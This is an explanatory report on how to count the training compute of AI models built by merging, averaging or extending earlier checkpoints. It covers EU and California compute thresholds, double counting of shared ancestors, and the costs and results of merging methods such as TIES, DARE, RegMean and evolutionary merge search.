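# Counting the Training Compute of Merged, Upcycled and Grown AI Models

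## What training compute measures and what a new model inherits

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers use it to compare models of different sizes and dates, and since 2023 governments have used it to decide which models to supervise. It is simple to count for a model that one developer trains once, from random starting values, on one body of data. But developers also make models by averaging several finished models into one, rebuilding a finished model as a larger one of another design, or starting a big network from the values of a small one. These methods need little new training, and plain averaging needs none, yet most of the resulting model's ability comes from the training of the earlier models.

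Anyone who reports a compute figure for such a model has to decide how much of the earlier training to count. The EU's law on AI refers to "cumulative" compute, but *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found no scientific consensus on which computing activities a cumulative count should include.

### Weights, tokens and checkpoints

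A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and an architecture, the fixed plan by which a computer combines those numbers with an input. The input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before training, the weights are random and the output is meaningless. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text. After every batch of text, an optimisation procedure slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced the error. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, pre-training took 90 to 99% of total training compute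 when the EU drafted its AI Act.

A large training run lasts weeks or months, so developers save the weights at intervals. Each saved copy is a checkpoint, and the published model is usually the last checkpoint. Anyone who has the file can continue training from there, on other data or towards another goal, without repeating the operations that produced it. Building on old weights is attractive because copying them costs almost nothing, while producing them may cost millions of dollars.

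Models also differ in how many of their parameters they use for each token. A dense model uses all of them. In a mixture of experts, part of the network consists of parallel sub-networks called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token through only some of them. The parameters a model uses to process one token are its active parameters.

### What a training run costs

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. It measures the amount of work done, not the speed of the chip, which is given in FLOP per second.

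To turn a token into a prediction, the computer multiplies nearly every parameter by some number and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, so this forward pass costs about 2N FLOP per token in a model with N parameters. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error and costs roughly twice as much, 4N. A run over D tokens therefore costs about

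C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Training a dense model with 7 billion parameters takes 1.4e10 (1.4 × 10^10) FLOP per token in the forward pass and 2.8e10 in the backward pass, or 4.2e10 in total. Training it on 2 trillion tokens of text therefore takes 8.4e22 FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that one Nvidia A100 chip running at peak speed performs 1.9e20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, the training run would occupy about 440 chips for a week. Erben and colleagues report that real training reaches only 20 to 60% of peak speed. At 40%, the developer would need about 1,100 chips to finish in the same time.

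For a mixture of experts, N counts only the active parameters. A model with 40 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active, takes about 1.2e23 FLOP to train on the same 2 trillion tokens. Putting all 40 billion into the formula would give 4.8e23, which is four times too high. Frozen weights are another exception, which matters for models built from older ones. If a developer freezes some weights and trains others around them, each frozen weight takes four operations per token instead of six, because the computer skips the step that updates it.

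The formula is an approximation that leaves out part of the work in the attention layers, which relate the tokens of a text to one another and need more compute as the text gets longer. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large dense model from Meta, Erben and colleagues compared the formula's 3.8e25 FLOP with a detailed count of 4.06e25, a gap of about 6%. Estimates from hardware records (number of chips, hours, peak speed and utilisation) differed more from the formula's, by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers to use either method, or another, as long as the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%.

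### Why regulators count operations

Regulators want to know how capable a model is and what harm it could do. Nobody can measure either before training, but regulators can use compute to forecast them. Scaling laws, which are empirical curves fitted to many training runs, show prediction error falling steadily as pre-training compute rises. Erben and colleagues report that compute is some guide to average performance across many tasks but a poor guide to performance on any single task.

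The other reasons are practical. A developer can work out the figure before training begins, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets. Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold covers the richest companies and spares small ones. The European Commission adds that compute combines model size and the amount of data in a single number. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as a first filter to select models for closer examination, and that tests of what a model can do should determine the safeguards.

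The lowest threshold in use is 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission generally regards a model trained with more compute than this as "general-purpose" if it can generate language, or images or video from text. It based the threshold on estimates of the training compute of eight models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases.

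The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The threshold is becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Amendments to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, but according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, they did not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models.

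American rules set a higher threshold, 10^26 operations. The figure appeared in a federal executive order of October 2023, which is no longer in force, and California adopted it in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explain that California's count includes later fine-tuning and other changes as well as the original training run. The 7-billion-parameter example, at 8.4e22 FLOP, is just under the lowest of these thresholds, and is about 1/120 of the EU's upper threshold and 1/1,200 of California's.

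Part of the case for compute thresholds depends on developers training from scratch. Heim and Koessler count it as a merit that a threshold is hard to dodge, because with a given architecture and training method, a developer who uses less compute gets a less capable model. That holds when training begins with random weights. A developer who begins with somebody else's finished weights can get a capable model with almost no further compute, and if the count covers only this later training, it no longer predicts the model's capability. Erben and colleagues describe a related danger, that companies will keep reusing the same pre-trained models and improve them with later training that takes little compute. They thought this would make compute thresholds useless as a preventive tool, though in 2025 they saw no sign that it had happened.

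### A model's ancestry as a graph

A family tree can show how a model descends from earlier checkpoints. Each node is a checkpoint, and each arrow is a training run that leads from one checkpoint to the next, labeled with the run's FLOP. The root is a set of random weights. When a developer combines several parents into one model, lines from all of them meet at a single node.

*Model Merging & Patching* (Shenaj, 2026), a set of university lecture slides, shows a "Model Atlas" that maps public models in the Stable Diffusion and Llama families. Its legend sorts them into roots, fine-tunes, adapters (small add-on sets of weights), quantizations (lower-precision copies), merges and "unknown". The "unknown" models are a practical obstacle to counting inherited compute, because nobody can add up training runs that weren't recorded. The legend also gives downloads but not FLOP, which a count of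 compute would need.

Suppose B is the 7-billion-parameter model from the example. One team fine-tunes it on 20 billion tokens of program code and gets F1. Another fine-tunes it on 20 billion tokens of medical text and gets F2. Each run uses 8.4e20 FLOP by the formula, or 1% of B's pre-training compute. A third team averages the weights of F1 and F2 and publishes the result as M.

```
                            8.4e20
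                        +-----------> F1 ---+
random      8.4e22      |                   |
weights ------------> B +                   +---> M
                        |   8.4e20          |
                        +-----------> F2 ---+
```

F1 and F2 are the parents of M, and B is their shared ancestor. The inherited compute of M is the compute used to train its parents and their ancestors, shown by all the arrows to the left of F1 and F2 in the drawing. Its new compute is the compute the third team used after the parents existed. Averaging takes one addition and one multiplication per parameter, or about 1.4e10 FLOP, the same as a forward pass of B on one token. Cumulative compute is the sum of inherited and new compute under a stated counting rule.

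The counting rule has to be explicit because adding the parents' totals counts their shared pre-training twice. F1 and F2 each have a total of 8.484e22 FLOP, including the pre-training of B. Adding these totals gives 1.70e23 for M, but B was pre-trained only once. Counting each arrow once gives 8.4e22 plus two times 8.4e20, or 8.57e22. The double counting moves M from below the 10^23 line to above it, and the error is well beyond the 30% that the Commission tolerates in the measurement itself.

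The error grows quickly with repeated merging. If developers fine-tune B in 128 ways and repeatedly merge the results in pairs, one model remains after seven rounds. Adding up the parents' totals at every round counts B's pre-training 128 times and gives 1.09e25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, although the computers involved executed only 1.9e23 FLOP.

Checkpoints from a single run overlap in the same way. Suppose a developer averages the final weights of B with a copy saved after 1.5 trillion tokens. The earlier copy took 6.3e22 FLOP to train and the final one took 8.4e22. Adding them gives 1.47e23 but counts the first 1.5 trillion tokens twice, so the distinct training is still 8.4e22 FLOP. A developer who starts only from the earlier copy inherits 6.3e22 FLOP, since the rest of the run never affected those weights. Abandoned experiments that branched off B are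 also excluded, because they did not contribute to M's weights.

The arrows track only the transfer of weights, but a model can also benefit from another by training on its outputs. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic training text for phi-4 with the stronger GPT-4o took the equivalent of about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training budget. GPT-4o contributed to phi-4 but is not its ancestor, so its influence needs separate accounting.

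Counting each arrow once avoids double-counting shared ancestors, but there is good evidence that some FLOPs improve a model more than others. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on a 2024 mathematics competition at the start of its reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps, using about one-fifth as much compute as the pre-training of its base model. Epoch AI uses this case to argue that a plain sum of FLOPs understates what such training adds. A sum can also overstate what merging adds. Erben and colleagues note that when developers combine two independently trained models, the compute behind them adds up but the capabilities do not rise in proportion. Another measure is the from-scratch equivalent, the compute needed to reach the same performance by training from random weights, which need not match any sum of arrows.

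Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually used only about 1% as much compute. The largest share they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Measuring fine-tuning compute would also be impractical, because many downstream developers repeatedly fine-tune the same base model. The R1-Zero figures have weakened the argument that fine-tuning compute is small enough to leave out. The practical objection still holds, especially for models like M, whose makers may know little about how the parent models were made.

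All these positions fit one expression. If c is the FLOP on an arrow and w is the multiplier a rule applies to it, the new model's cumulative compute is the sum of w × c over all the arrows that lead to that model. Heim and Koessler set w to 1 for pre-training and to 0 for everything later. Counting each run once sets w to 1 throughout, and the faulty sum for M sets it to 2 for the pre-training of B. A rule that counts only new compute gives M a total of 1.4e10 FLOP, thirteen orders of magnitude below the faulty sum, for the same file of weights. The open question is which arrows should count toward the new model, and with what multiplier.

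## Averaging and merging the weights of trained models

Model merging combines the weights of several trained models into one set. The simplest method is to average the corresponding weights, which produces a new model of the same size and architecture. Nearly all the compute behind the new model went into training the original models, and the amount depends on how those models are related. They may be checkpoints from one training run, fine-tunes of the same base model, or networks that started from different random weights.

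### Checkpoints from one run

Izmailov and colleagues introduced stochastic weight averaging in 2018. The developer keeps the learning rate (the size of the adjustment after each batch) fairly high late in training, saves checkpoints at intervals and averages their weights. At a high learning rate, the weights keep jumping around a good solution because each batch moves them in a slightly different direction. Averaging cancels much of this movement. Developers more commonly shrink the jumps by lowering the learning rate towards the end of the run, which is called decay or annealing.

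Simple algebra shows how close the two remedies are. Suppose a developer saves four checkpoints, the first with weights θ, and the weights change by u1, u2 and u3 between one checkpoint and the next. The last checkpoint is then θ + u1 + u2 + u3, and the average of all four is

θ + 3/4 u1 + 1/2 u2 + 1/4 u3.

The average includes less of each later change to the weights, much as if the learning rate had fallen step by step. The match is only approximate, because a run with smaller steps would have reached different weights and computed different changes. *WSM* (2025) describes how to convert various decay schedules into approximately equivalent averages.

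ByteDance Seed ran the largest published experiments, reported in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025). ByteDance pre-trained dense models of up to 70 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models of up to 200 billion, with 20 billion active. With a constant learning rate, averaging weights raised scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 31.1 to 36.6 for a model with 1.3 billion active parameters and from 54.3 to 61.6 for one with 10 billion.

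The team also compared three kinds of average. A simple moving average gives n checkpoints the coefficient 1/n each. A weighted moving average gives later checkpoints linearly larger coefficients. An exponential moving average updates a running average A with each new checkpoint M:

A_new = α × M + (1 − α) × A_old,

so that older checkpoints fade out exponentially. After 204 billion tokens, when the weights were still changing fast, the linear scheme did best. Later the differences almost vanished, and the team settled on a simple average of ten checkpoints. By the end of training, averaging three scored nearly one point lower than averaging fifteen. *Extra-Merge* (2026) also prefers the simple average, which gave a lower and steadier validation loss than two exponential ones.

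Averaging checkpoints from one run does not add a second training history. The average in the four-checkpoint example contains only θ and changes that the same run produced. Suppose the last ten checkpoints of B, the 7-billion-parameter model from the previous section, are averaged at intervals of 8 billion tokens. Their training totals add up to 8.2e23 FLOP, but the average inherits only 8.4e22 FLOP.

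Averaging can save developers the separate run they normally branch off to learn how good a half-trained model would be after learning-rate decay. ByteDance Seed forked a model with 1.3 billion active parameters at 1.4 trillion tokens and trained both branches on another 250 billion, one with decay and one without. Averages of checkpoints from the branch without decay were better than the decayed model at first and about equal later. The decay branch took about 2.0e21 FLOP by the 6ND formula, or 18% of what the model had used before the fork. Developers who skip such test branches save that compute, but the branches would not have counted as ancestors of the final model anyway.

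According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia averaged recent checkpoints over three window lengths throughout a 25-trillion-token run and used the best result to estimate the model's quality. The advantage over single checkpoints narrowed once the learning-rate decay began, but the base model Nvidia chose for post-training was still an average over a 500-billion-token window. Meta also used merging in the pre-training of Llama 3.1, but ByteDance Seed notes that Meta did not publish the details.

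### Soups, task vectors, TIES and DARE

Meta also averaged Llama 3 checkpoints that it had trained with different settings and data mixtures, as Khalifa, Tan and colleagues (2024) report in *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them*. Such checkpoints come from separate branches, each with training that the others lack.

The basic formula for combining k branches is the model soup, a name that Wortsman and colleagues gave it in 2022:

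θ_merged = α1 θ1 + α2 θ2 + … + αk θk,

where each θ is one parent's full set of weights and the coefficients α are non-negative and add up to 1. A uniform soup sets every coefficient to 1/k. In a greedy soup, the developer ranks the candidates by their scores on validation data and adds them one at a time, keeping each only if the average does not get worse.

Ilharco and colleagues rewrote the operation in terms of what fine-tuning changed. A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base, v_i = θ_i − θ_0, and task arithmetic adds the vectors back to the base with a scaling factor λ:

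θ_merged = θ_0 + λ (v1 + v2 + … + vk).

When λ = 1/k, the formula gives the uniform soup. It is helpful for counting compute because the base appears in it only once, however many parents there are, and each parent adds only the changes from its own fine-tuning. The ancestry graph likewise counts each training run once.

Task vectors often conflict. One fine-tune raises a weight, another lowers it, and the average wipes out both changes. TIES, which Yadav and colleagues published in 2023, deals with this in three steps:

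1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the largest changes and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign: for each weight, decide whether the remaining changes point mostly up or mostly down.
3. Merge: average only the changes that agree with the elected sign, and add the result to the base.

If four fine-tunes change one weight by +0.9, +0.3, −0.4 and +0.02, a plain average gives a change of +0.205. TIES trims the +0.02, chooses the positive sign, drops the −0.4, and averages the remaining +0.9 and +0.3 to get +0.6.

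DARE randomly sets a fraction p of the changes in each task vector to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). At p = 0.8, it keeps about one change in five and makes it five times as large, so the expected value of each change stays the same. The thinned vectors overlap less when the developer adds them together. In an example that ByteDance Seed cites, using DARE to merge WizardLM, a general instruction-following model, with WizardMath raised WizardLM's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 2.2 to 66.3. WizardMath's developers had already spent compute on the mathematical training behind that increase.

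### Why relatives can be averaged and strangers usually cannot

Averaging two good networks does not guarantee a good network. The usual test is to measure the loss (the prediction error) along the straight line between the two sets of weights, using the mixtures (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B with t between 0 and 1. The loss barrier is the highest rise above the loss expected from the losses at the two ends. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity and their average works about as well as they do.

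Fine-tunes of a common base usually pass this test. The long pre-training settled what each part of the network does, and fine-tuning moves the weights only a short distance. Independently trained networks usually fail it, even when they have learned the same task equally well. The main reason is that the order of the neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary. A developer can swap two neurons, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing any output.

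For example, suppose network A has two hidden neurons. The first passes on the first input if it is positive and has an output weight of +1. The second does the same for the second input and has an output weight of −1. Network B has the same neurons in the opposite order, so it computes the same function. Averaging the two networks' weights gives two identical neurons, each receiving half of the first input plus half of the second, with output weights of (+1 − 1)/2 = 0. The merged network therefore returns zero for every input. If the developer swaps B's neurons before averaging, the merged network is identical to A.

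Permutation alignment searches for such a reordering in real networks. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), presents a way to align several networks at once by mapping them all into a shared arrangement, so no single network has to serve as the reference. Alignment lowers the barrier but may not remove it, because two large networks trained separately rarely learn exactly matching neurons.

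Merging two models that share no ancestor doubles the compute count, because both pre-training runs belong in the total. The merged model may still be useless if the developer averages the parents' weights without aligning them first.

### What the arithmetic costs

For each parameter, the computer multiplies each parent's value by its coefficient and adds the product to a running total. A merge of k parents with N parameters therefore takes about 2kN FLOP. Four 7-billion-parameter models take

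2 × 4 × 7e9 = 5.6e10 FLOP,

about as much as running one of them on four tokens. Pre-training B took 8.4e22 FLOP, or 1.5 trillion times as much. (An equal-weight average is cheaper still, as it needs only one multiplication per parameter at the end.) An A100 chip at peak speed would finish in under a millisecond, and reading the four files from disk takes far longer. TIES and DARE add sorting, comparisons and random draws, but the cost remains negligible next to any training run.

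Some methods also need data. RegMean chooses the merged weights of each linear layer so that the layer's outputs stay as close as possible to those of every parent on that parent's own task. The problem is an ordinary linear regression with an exact solution:

W_merged = (G1 + … + Gk)^−1 (G1 W1 + … + Gk Wk), with G_i = X_iᵀ X_i.

W_i is the layer's weight matrix in parent i, and X_i holds the layer's inputs when that parent processes sample data. A parent gets more weight for the input features that its own task uses heavily. In practice, the method also shrinks the off-diagonal entries of each G to keep the solution stable.

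To obtain X_i, the developer has to run data through each parent. *RegMean++* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2025) adds a further pass. The original method merges each layer using inputs from the parent's own earlier layers, but in the finished model those earlier layers are merged too, and their outputs are slightly different. RegMean++ instead feeds each layer the outputs of the layers already merged. If a developer used a million tokens per parent, one forward pass through each of four 7-billion-parameter models would take 5.6e16 FLOP, which is about two million times the compute for averaging and roughly a millionth of the compute for pre-training. RegMean++ would need about twice as much, before counting the compute for the matrices.

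Nguyen and colleagues merged eight fine-tunes of a small image model, ViT-B/32, each trained on a different classification task. The table gives the mean accuracy over all eight tasks.

| Method | Needs besides the weights | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model soup | nothing | 66.3% |
| Task arithmetic | base model | 67.5% |
| TIES | base model | 71.9% |
| RegMean | base model not needed; data and forward passes | 82.4% |
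| TSV-M | base model | 83.1% |
| RegMean++ | data and more forward passes | 84.4% |
| One model trained on all eight tasks | joint training | 88.6% |
| Eight separate fine-tunes | no merging | 90.3% |

The six merges have the same parents and inherited compute, but their accuracies span 18 points. TSV-M, which Crisostomi describes, breaks each layer's task vector into its main directions and reduces the overlap between tasks. It slightly outscores RegMean without using data or running any forward passes. All six merges score below joint training. Developers can also avoid the conflict between tasks by keeping the branches side by side as experts in a larger model, though this adds parameters.

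### The DeepSeek Chimera

The best-documented merge of very large models used two descendants of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. R1 writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, while V3-0324 answers directly and more briefly. In *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) aimed to combine R1's reasoning with V3-0324's brevity.

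Their method works on whole tensors, the blocks of weights that make up the layers. If a tensor belongs to a chosen set and differs between the parents by more than a threshold δ, its merged value is λ1 W1 + λ2 W2. Otherwise the merged model keeps V3-0324's tensor. The team varied the proportions, the threshold and the set of tensors, and tested the results mainly on a 2024 mathematics competition and a conversation benchmark. Every combination produced a working model. Klagges and colleagues take this as support for the idea that the parents lie in a "shared loss valley", as they would if linear mode connectivity held between related models of this size.

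General ability improved smoothly as R1's share rose, but one behaviour appeared abruptly. R1 ends its reasoning with a special marker, and V3-0324 never does. Merges with an R1 share of 0.504 or more usually produced the marker, while those with a smaller share generally did not. A merged model's behaviour can therefore change sharply while the compute used to make it stays the same.

The model that the team released, DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera, takes all of R1's routed experts and everything else from V3-0324, including the attention layers, the router and the shared experts that process every token, without averaging any weights. It scored about as well as R1 while producing about 40% fewer output tokens. The team acknowledges that it used few benchmarks, and others have had less success with merging for the same purpose. Klagges and colleagues cite tests on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters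 in which merging made answers much shorter only when it also weakened reasoning, and work by the Kimi team in which fine-tuning with a length penalty saved more tokens than merging did.

R1 contributes more than "only the routed experts" suggests. The router activates 8 of the 256 routed experts in each layer, and the 248 idle ones account for the 634 billion parameter difference between the model's total and active counts. All 256 must then hold about 654 billion parameters, or 97% of the model. The remaining 3% is used for every token, so both parents matter. Copying tensors takes no arithmetic, and even a full weighted average of the two models would take only about 2.7e12 FLOP. The inherited compute is V3's training, counted once, plus the two later runs that led to R1 and V3-0324.

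### How gains change as parents are added

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured what each further parent is worth. They started from Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on nine domains of mathematics, science and programming. They then built 10,866 merges by plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. For a model of size N with k parents, the average loss on held-out text follows

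L(N, k) = L∞(N) + A(N) / (k + b),

where L∞ is a floor that no number of parents can break through, A sets how much there is to gain and b is a small constant. Both L∞ and A tend to fall as the model gets larger.

Each task vector has a direction shared by all the fine-tunes and a deviation of its own. Averaging k vectors keeps the shared direction and divides the variance of the deviations by k. Close to the base, the loss surface is roughly bowl-shaped, so a deviation adds loss in proportion to its square. The expected excess loss therefore also falls as 1/k, which explains the shape of the curve.

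Most of the gain therefore comes early. Five of the nine parents delivered 85% of the total improvement, and six delivered 90%. If each parent were a fine-tune of B that took 8.4e20 FLOP, the first five would add 4.2e21 FLOP of inherited compute for 85% of the gain, and the last four would add 3.4e21 for the remaining 15%. The FLOP count rises linearly with the number of parents, while the benefit levels off. At twenty such parents, the cumulative compute would pass the EU's 10^23 threshold, although the twentieth parent would hardly change the loss.

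The choice of method also mattered less with more parents. At 32 billion parameters and eight parents, the four methods differed by about 2% or less, which agrees with a 2024 study of large-scale merging by Yadav and colleagues. Benchmark scores levelled off sooner than the loss, at about three parents in some tests. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the law predicts benchmark scores.

The results of Nguyen and colleagues seem to show the opposite. As the number of image tasks rose from a few to twenty, the accuracy of soups, task arithmetic and TIES fell noticeably, though RegMean, RegMean++ and TSV-M held up well. Much of the difference comes from what the two teams measured. In the cross-domain tests, Wang and colleagues scored every merge on the same nine domains, so a new parent could add knowledge that was already being tested. Nguyen and colleagues scored each merge only on the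 tasks of its own parents, so each new parent made the test harder. The language-model parents were probably also easier to merge, because they were all trained on solutions written by a single model, DeepSeek-R1. The inverse-k law is good evidence for merging similar fine-tunes but weaker evidence for merging very different ones.

### Merging compared with joint training

A developer who wants one model to learn from two bodies of data can train it on both, or train two models and merge them. In *MEMO*, Quek, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared these options for a "memory model", a small language model that learns the contents of a document collection and answers questions from a larger model. They split NarrativeQA, a benchmark about books and film scripts, into halves of about 640,000 question-and-answer pairs and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct separately on each. They tried 14 merge settings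 and kept the best, a TIES merge that retained 30% of the weight changes.

The comparison assumes that the second half of the data arrives later. Training on each half takes about 24 hours on a server with eight H100 chips, so a developer who merges spends 48 hours. A developer who retrains the base model on all the data spends 24 hours on the first half and then 48 on the combined data, for a total of 72. Merging saves 33%, and the saving grows with the number of collections. With ten, merging would take 240 hours and retraining would take 1,320.

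Merging was much less accurate than retraining. With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the larger model, accuracy was 26.85% after retraining and 15.81% after merging. With Gemini-3-Flash, it was 53.58% and 34.47%. Quek and colleagues write that the merged memory still beats every retrieval baseline, meaning the systems that look up passages in the documents, but in their results this is true only with Gemini-3-Flash. With the Qwen model, two of those baselines scored above 20%.

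Merging reduces the developer's total compute for memory training by 33%, but it doesn't reduce the compute that went into the final model. The retrained model comes from the 48-hour run alone, because its developer discarded the earlier 24-hour model. The merged model comes from two 24-hour runs. Both models have the same base, the same data and 48 hours of memory training, yet the retrained model is 11 to 19 points more accurate. In this experiment, the same compute produced a much less accurate model when split between separate branches than in a joint run.

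Wang and colleagues report a more favorable result, in which merging comes close to joint fine-tuning on all domains for a negligible number of GPU-hours. That number can be negligible only if it excludes the training of the nine parent models, so it describes the compute needed by someone who already has them.

### Weak and rejected candidates

Developers of large models accumulate checkpoints that they never release. Khalifa and colleagues took 16 such checkpoints, each from a separate run in the development of a 104-billion-parameter model. Half came from supervised fine-tuning and half from preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the answers that people prefer. The checkpoints from fine-tuning tended to write better code, and those from preference optimisation followed instructions better. An automated search adjusted the 16 coefficients of a soup to get the best average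 score on two or three chosen tests.

On the programming and instruction-following tests, the best single checkpoint averaged 64.4, a uniform soup of all 16 averaged 66.0 and the optimised soup averaged 68.0. For programming and multi-step reasoning, the figures were 40.5, 42.7 and 44.4. Uniformly averaging all 16 checkpoints, including the failures, therefore gave about half of the optimised soup's improvement over the best single checkpoint. The whole procedure took about 10% of the compute used for fine-tuning and preference training of one such model. Nearly all of that must have gone into testing candidate merges, since combining 16 models of this size takes only 3.3e12 FLOP.

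The best soups included weak checkpoints. One model, trained purely on code, answered every question with a program and scored 0% on the reasoning test. The best soup for programming and reasoning still gave it a coefficient of 0.09, above the 0.0625 it would get from equal weighting of all 16 checkpoints. Even for the combination of three tests, where the search set more coefficients to zero, each of the top five solutions used at least nine checkpoints.

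Those coefficients are weak evidence that so many checkpoints were useful. The search started from equal shares and tried only 50 combinations, which is few for 16 unknowns, so many checkpoints may have kept a share only because the search was too short to remove them. In a more convincing experiment, Khalifa and colleagues repeated the search with only the best 2, 4, 8 or 16 checkpoints, and the larger pools tended to give better compromises between the tests. Checkpoints that a developer would have thrown away did improve the merge, though the experiment does not show how much any one of them added.

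Suppose a team fine-tunes B in ten ways, at 8.4e20 FLOP each, and a greedy soup keeps four. Those four runs add 3.4e21 FLOP to the merged model's inherited compute. The other six used 5.0e21 FLOP, but they get a coefficient of zero, so none of their changes to B's weights are in the result. They still informed the team's choice of weights, because a developer with ten candidates can usually pick a better four than one who trained only four. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model. Read literally, that includes the code-only checkpoint, with its coefficient of 0.09, and excludes the six rejects, although published rules differ on discarded branches. An outsider needs the merge coefficients to apply such a test, because a checkpoint's scores do not show whether it was merged.

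## Searching for a good merge

Evolutionary merging is a larger version of the coefficient search that Khalifa and colleagues ran. A program generates candidate merges, scores each one on a task and uses the scores to choose the next candidates. Nearly all of the compute goes to running the candidates on test questions to score them.

### Evolving the mixing weights

Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, developed the method at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. They wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. Their parents were three fine-tunes of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model: Shisa Gamma, which was trained on Japanese, and WizardMath and Abel, which specialised in English mathematics. The search had four steps:

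1. Encode the merge as numbers. The team gave each parent a mixing weight and a density, which is the share of its changes that DARE and TIES keep. Three parents make six numbers.
2. Propose candidates. An algorithm called CMA-ES draws a batch of settings from a bell-shaped distribution around its current best guess. For six numbers, the team's formula gives batches of nine.
3. Build and score them. Each merged model answers 1,069 school mathematics problems in Japanese. An answer counts as correct only if the final number is right and the reasoning is in Japanese.
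4. Move the distribution towards the settings that scored best, adjust its spread and draw the next batch.

After trying 1,000 candidates, the team kept the most accurate one and tested it on 250 other problems. The table gives the results and an average score over nine tests of general Japanese. The path searches are explained below.

| Model | Parameters | Mathematics in Japanese | General Japanese |
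|---|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma | 7 billion | 9.6% | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 7 billion | 18.4% | 60.1 |
| Abel | 7 billion | 30.0% | 56.5 |
| DARE-TIES merge without a search | 7 billion | 35.2% | 66.3 |
| Weight search | 7 billion | 52.0% | 70.5 |
| Path search | 10 billion | 36.4% | 53.2 |
| Weight search, then path search | 10 billion | 55.2% | 66.2 |

The merge made without a search used settings from a popular tutorial. It has the same parents and inherited compute as the merge found by the weight search, so the 17-point difference between them comes entirely from better values for six settings.

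The search can still find a good merge when some of the parent models are irrelevant. When Akiba and colleagues added four irrelevant parents, such as a German model and a biomedical model, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 48.4%. With eight, it fell to 40.8%. The method also worked on a model that answers questions about images. Merging Shisa Gamma with the language part of LLaVA-1.6 raised LLaVA's score on a Japanese image benchmark from 14.3 to 19.7.

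### Choosing a path through the layers

The second kind of search changes the order in which a token passes through the layers and leaves every weight as it is. For example, a token may go from a layer of model A to a layer of model B and later return to A. The merged model can have more layers than either parent, which is why the path-searched models in the table have 10 billion parameters.

Two parent models with 32 layers each provide 64 layers to choose from. If each of 60 steps can use any layer or be skipped, there are 65^60 possible paths, or about 10^109. Akiba and colleagues reduced this number by laying out all the layers in order, repeating the sequence three times and searching only over which of the 192 slots to switch on. That leaves 2^192 combinations, or about 6 × 10^57. The search also sets scaling factors for the signal between layers, because a layer may receive inputs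 unlike those it was trained on. Removing these factors from the 10-billion-parameter successor to the finished 7-billion-parameter merge lowered its performance by more than 20%.

The path search ran for 100 generations of 128 candidates and scored each candidate on a batch of 200 problems. It needed 2.56 million answers, compared with 1.07 million for the weight search, and gained much less. Some of the changes it found simply deleted layers. In a test with 13-billion-parameter parents, the search skipped layer 30 of the mathematics model. When the team removed only that layer from the original mathematics model, the model's score rose from 8% to 10%.

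*Black-Box Optimization of Mixed Binary-Continuous Variables* (2026) notes that nobody had formally analysed the structure of this search problem, which makes it hard to choose a suitable algorithm. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past scores to pick the next candidate, finds competitive mixing weights with far fewer trials than evolutionary search. Bayesian optimisation struggles with layer paths, where many of the choices are on or off.

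### What a search costs

Scoring takes only forward passes, at 2N FLOP per token, so the cost of a search is

candidates × test items × tokens per item × 2 × parameters.

With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 items, 500 tokens per item and 7 billion parameters, this comes to

1,000 × 1,000 × 500 × 2 × 7e9 = 7e18 FLOP.

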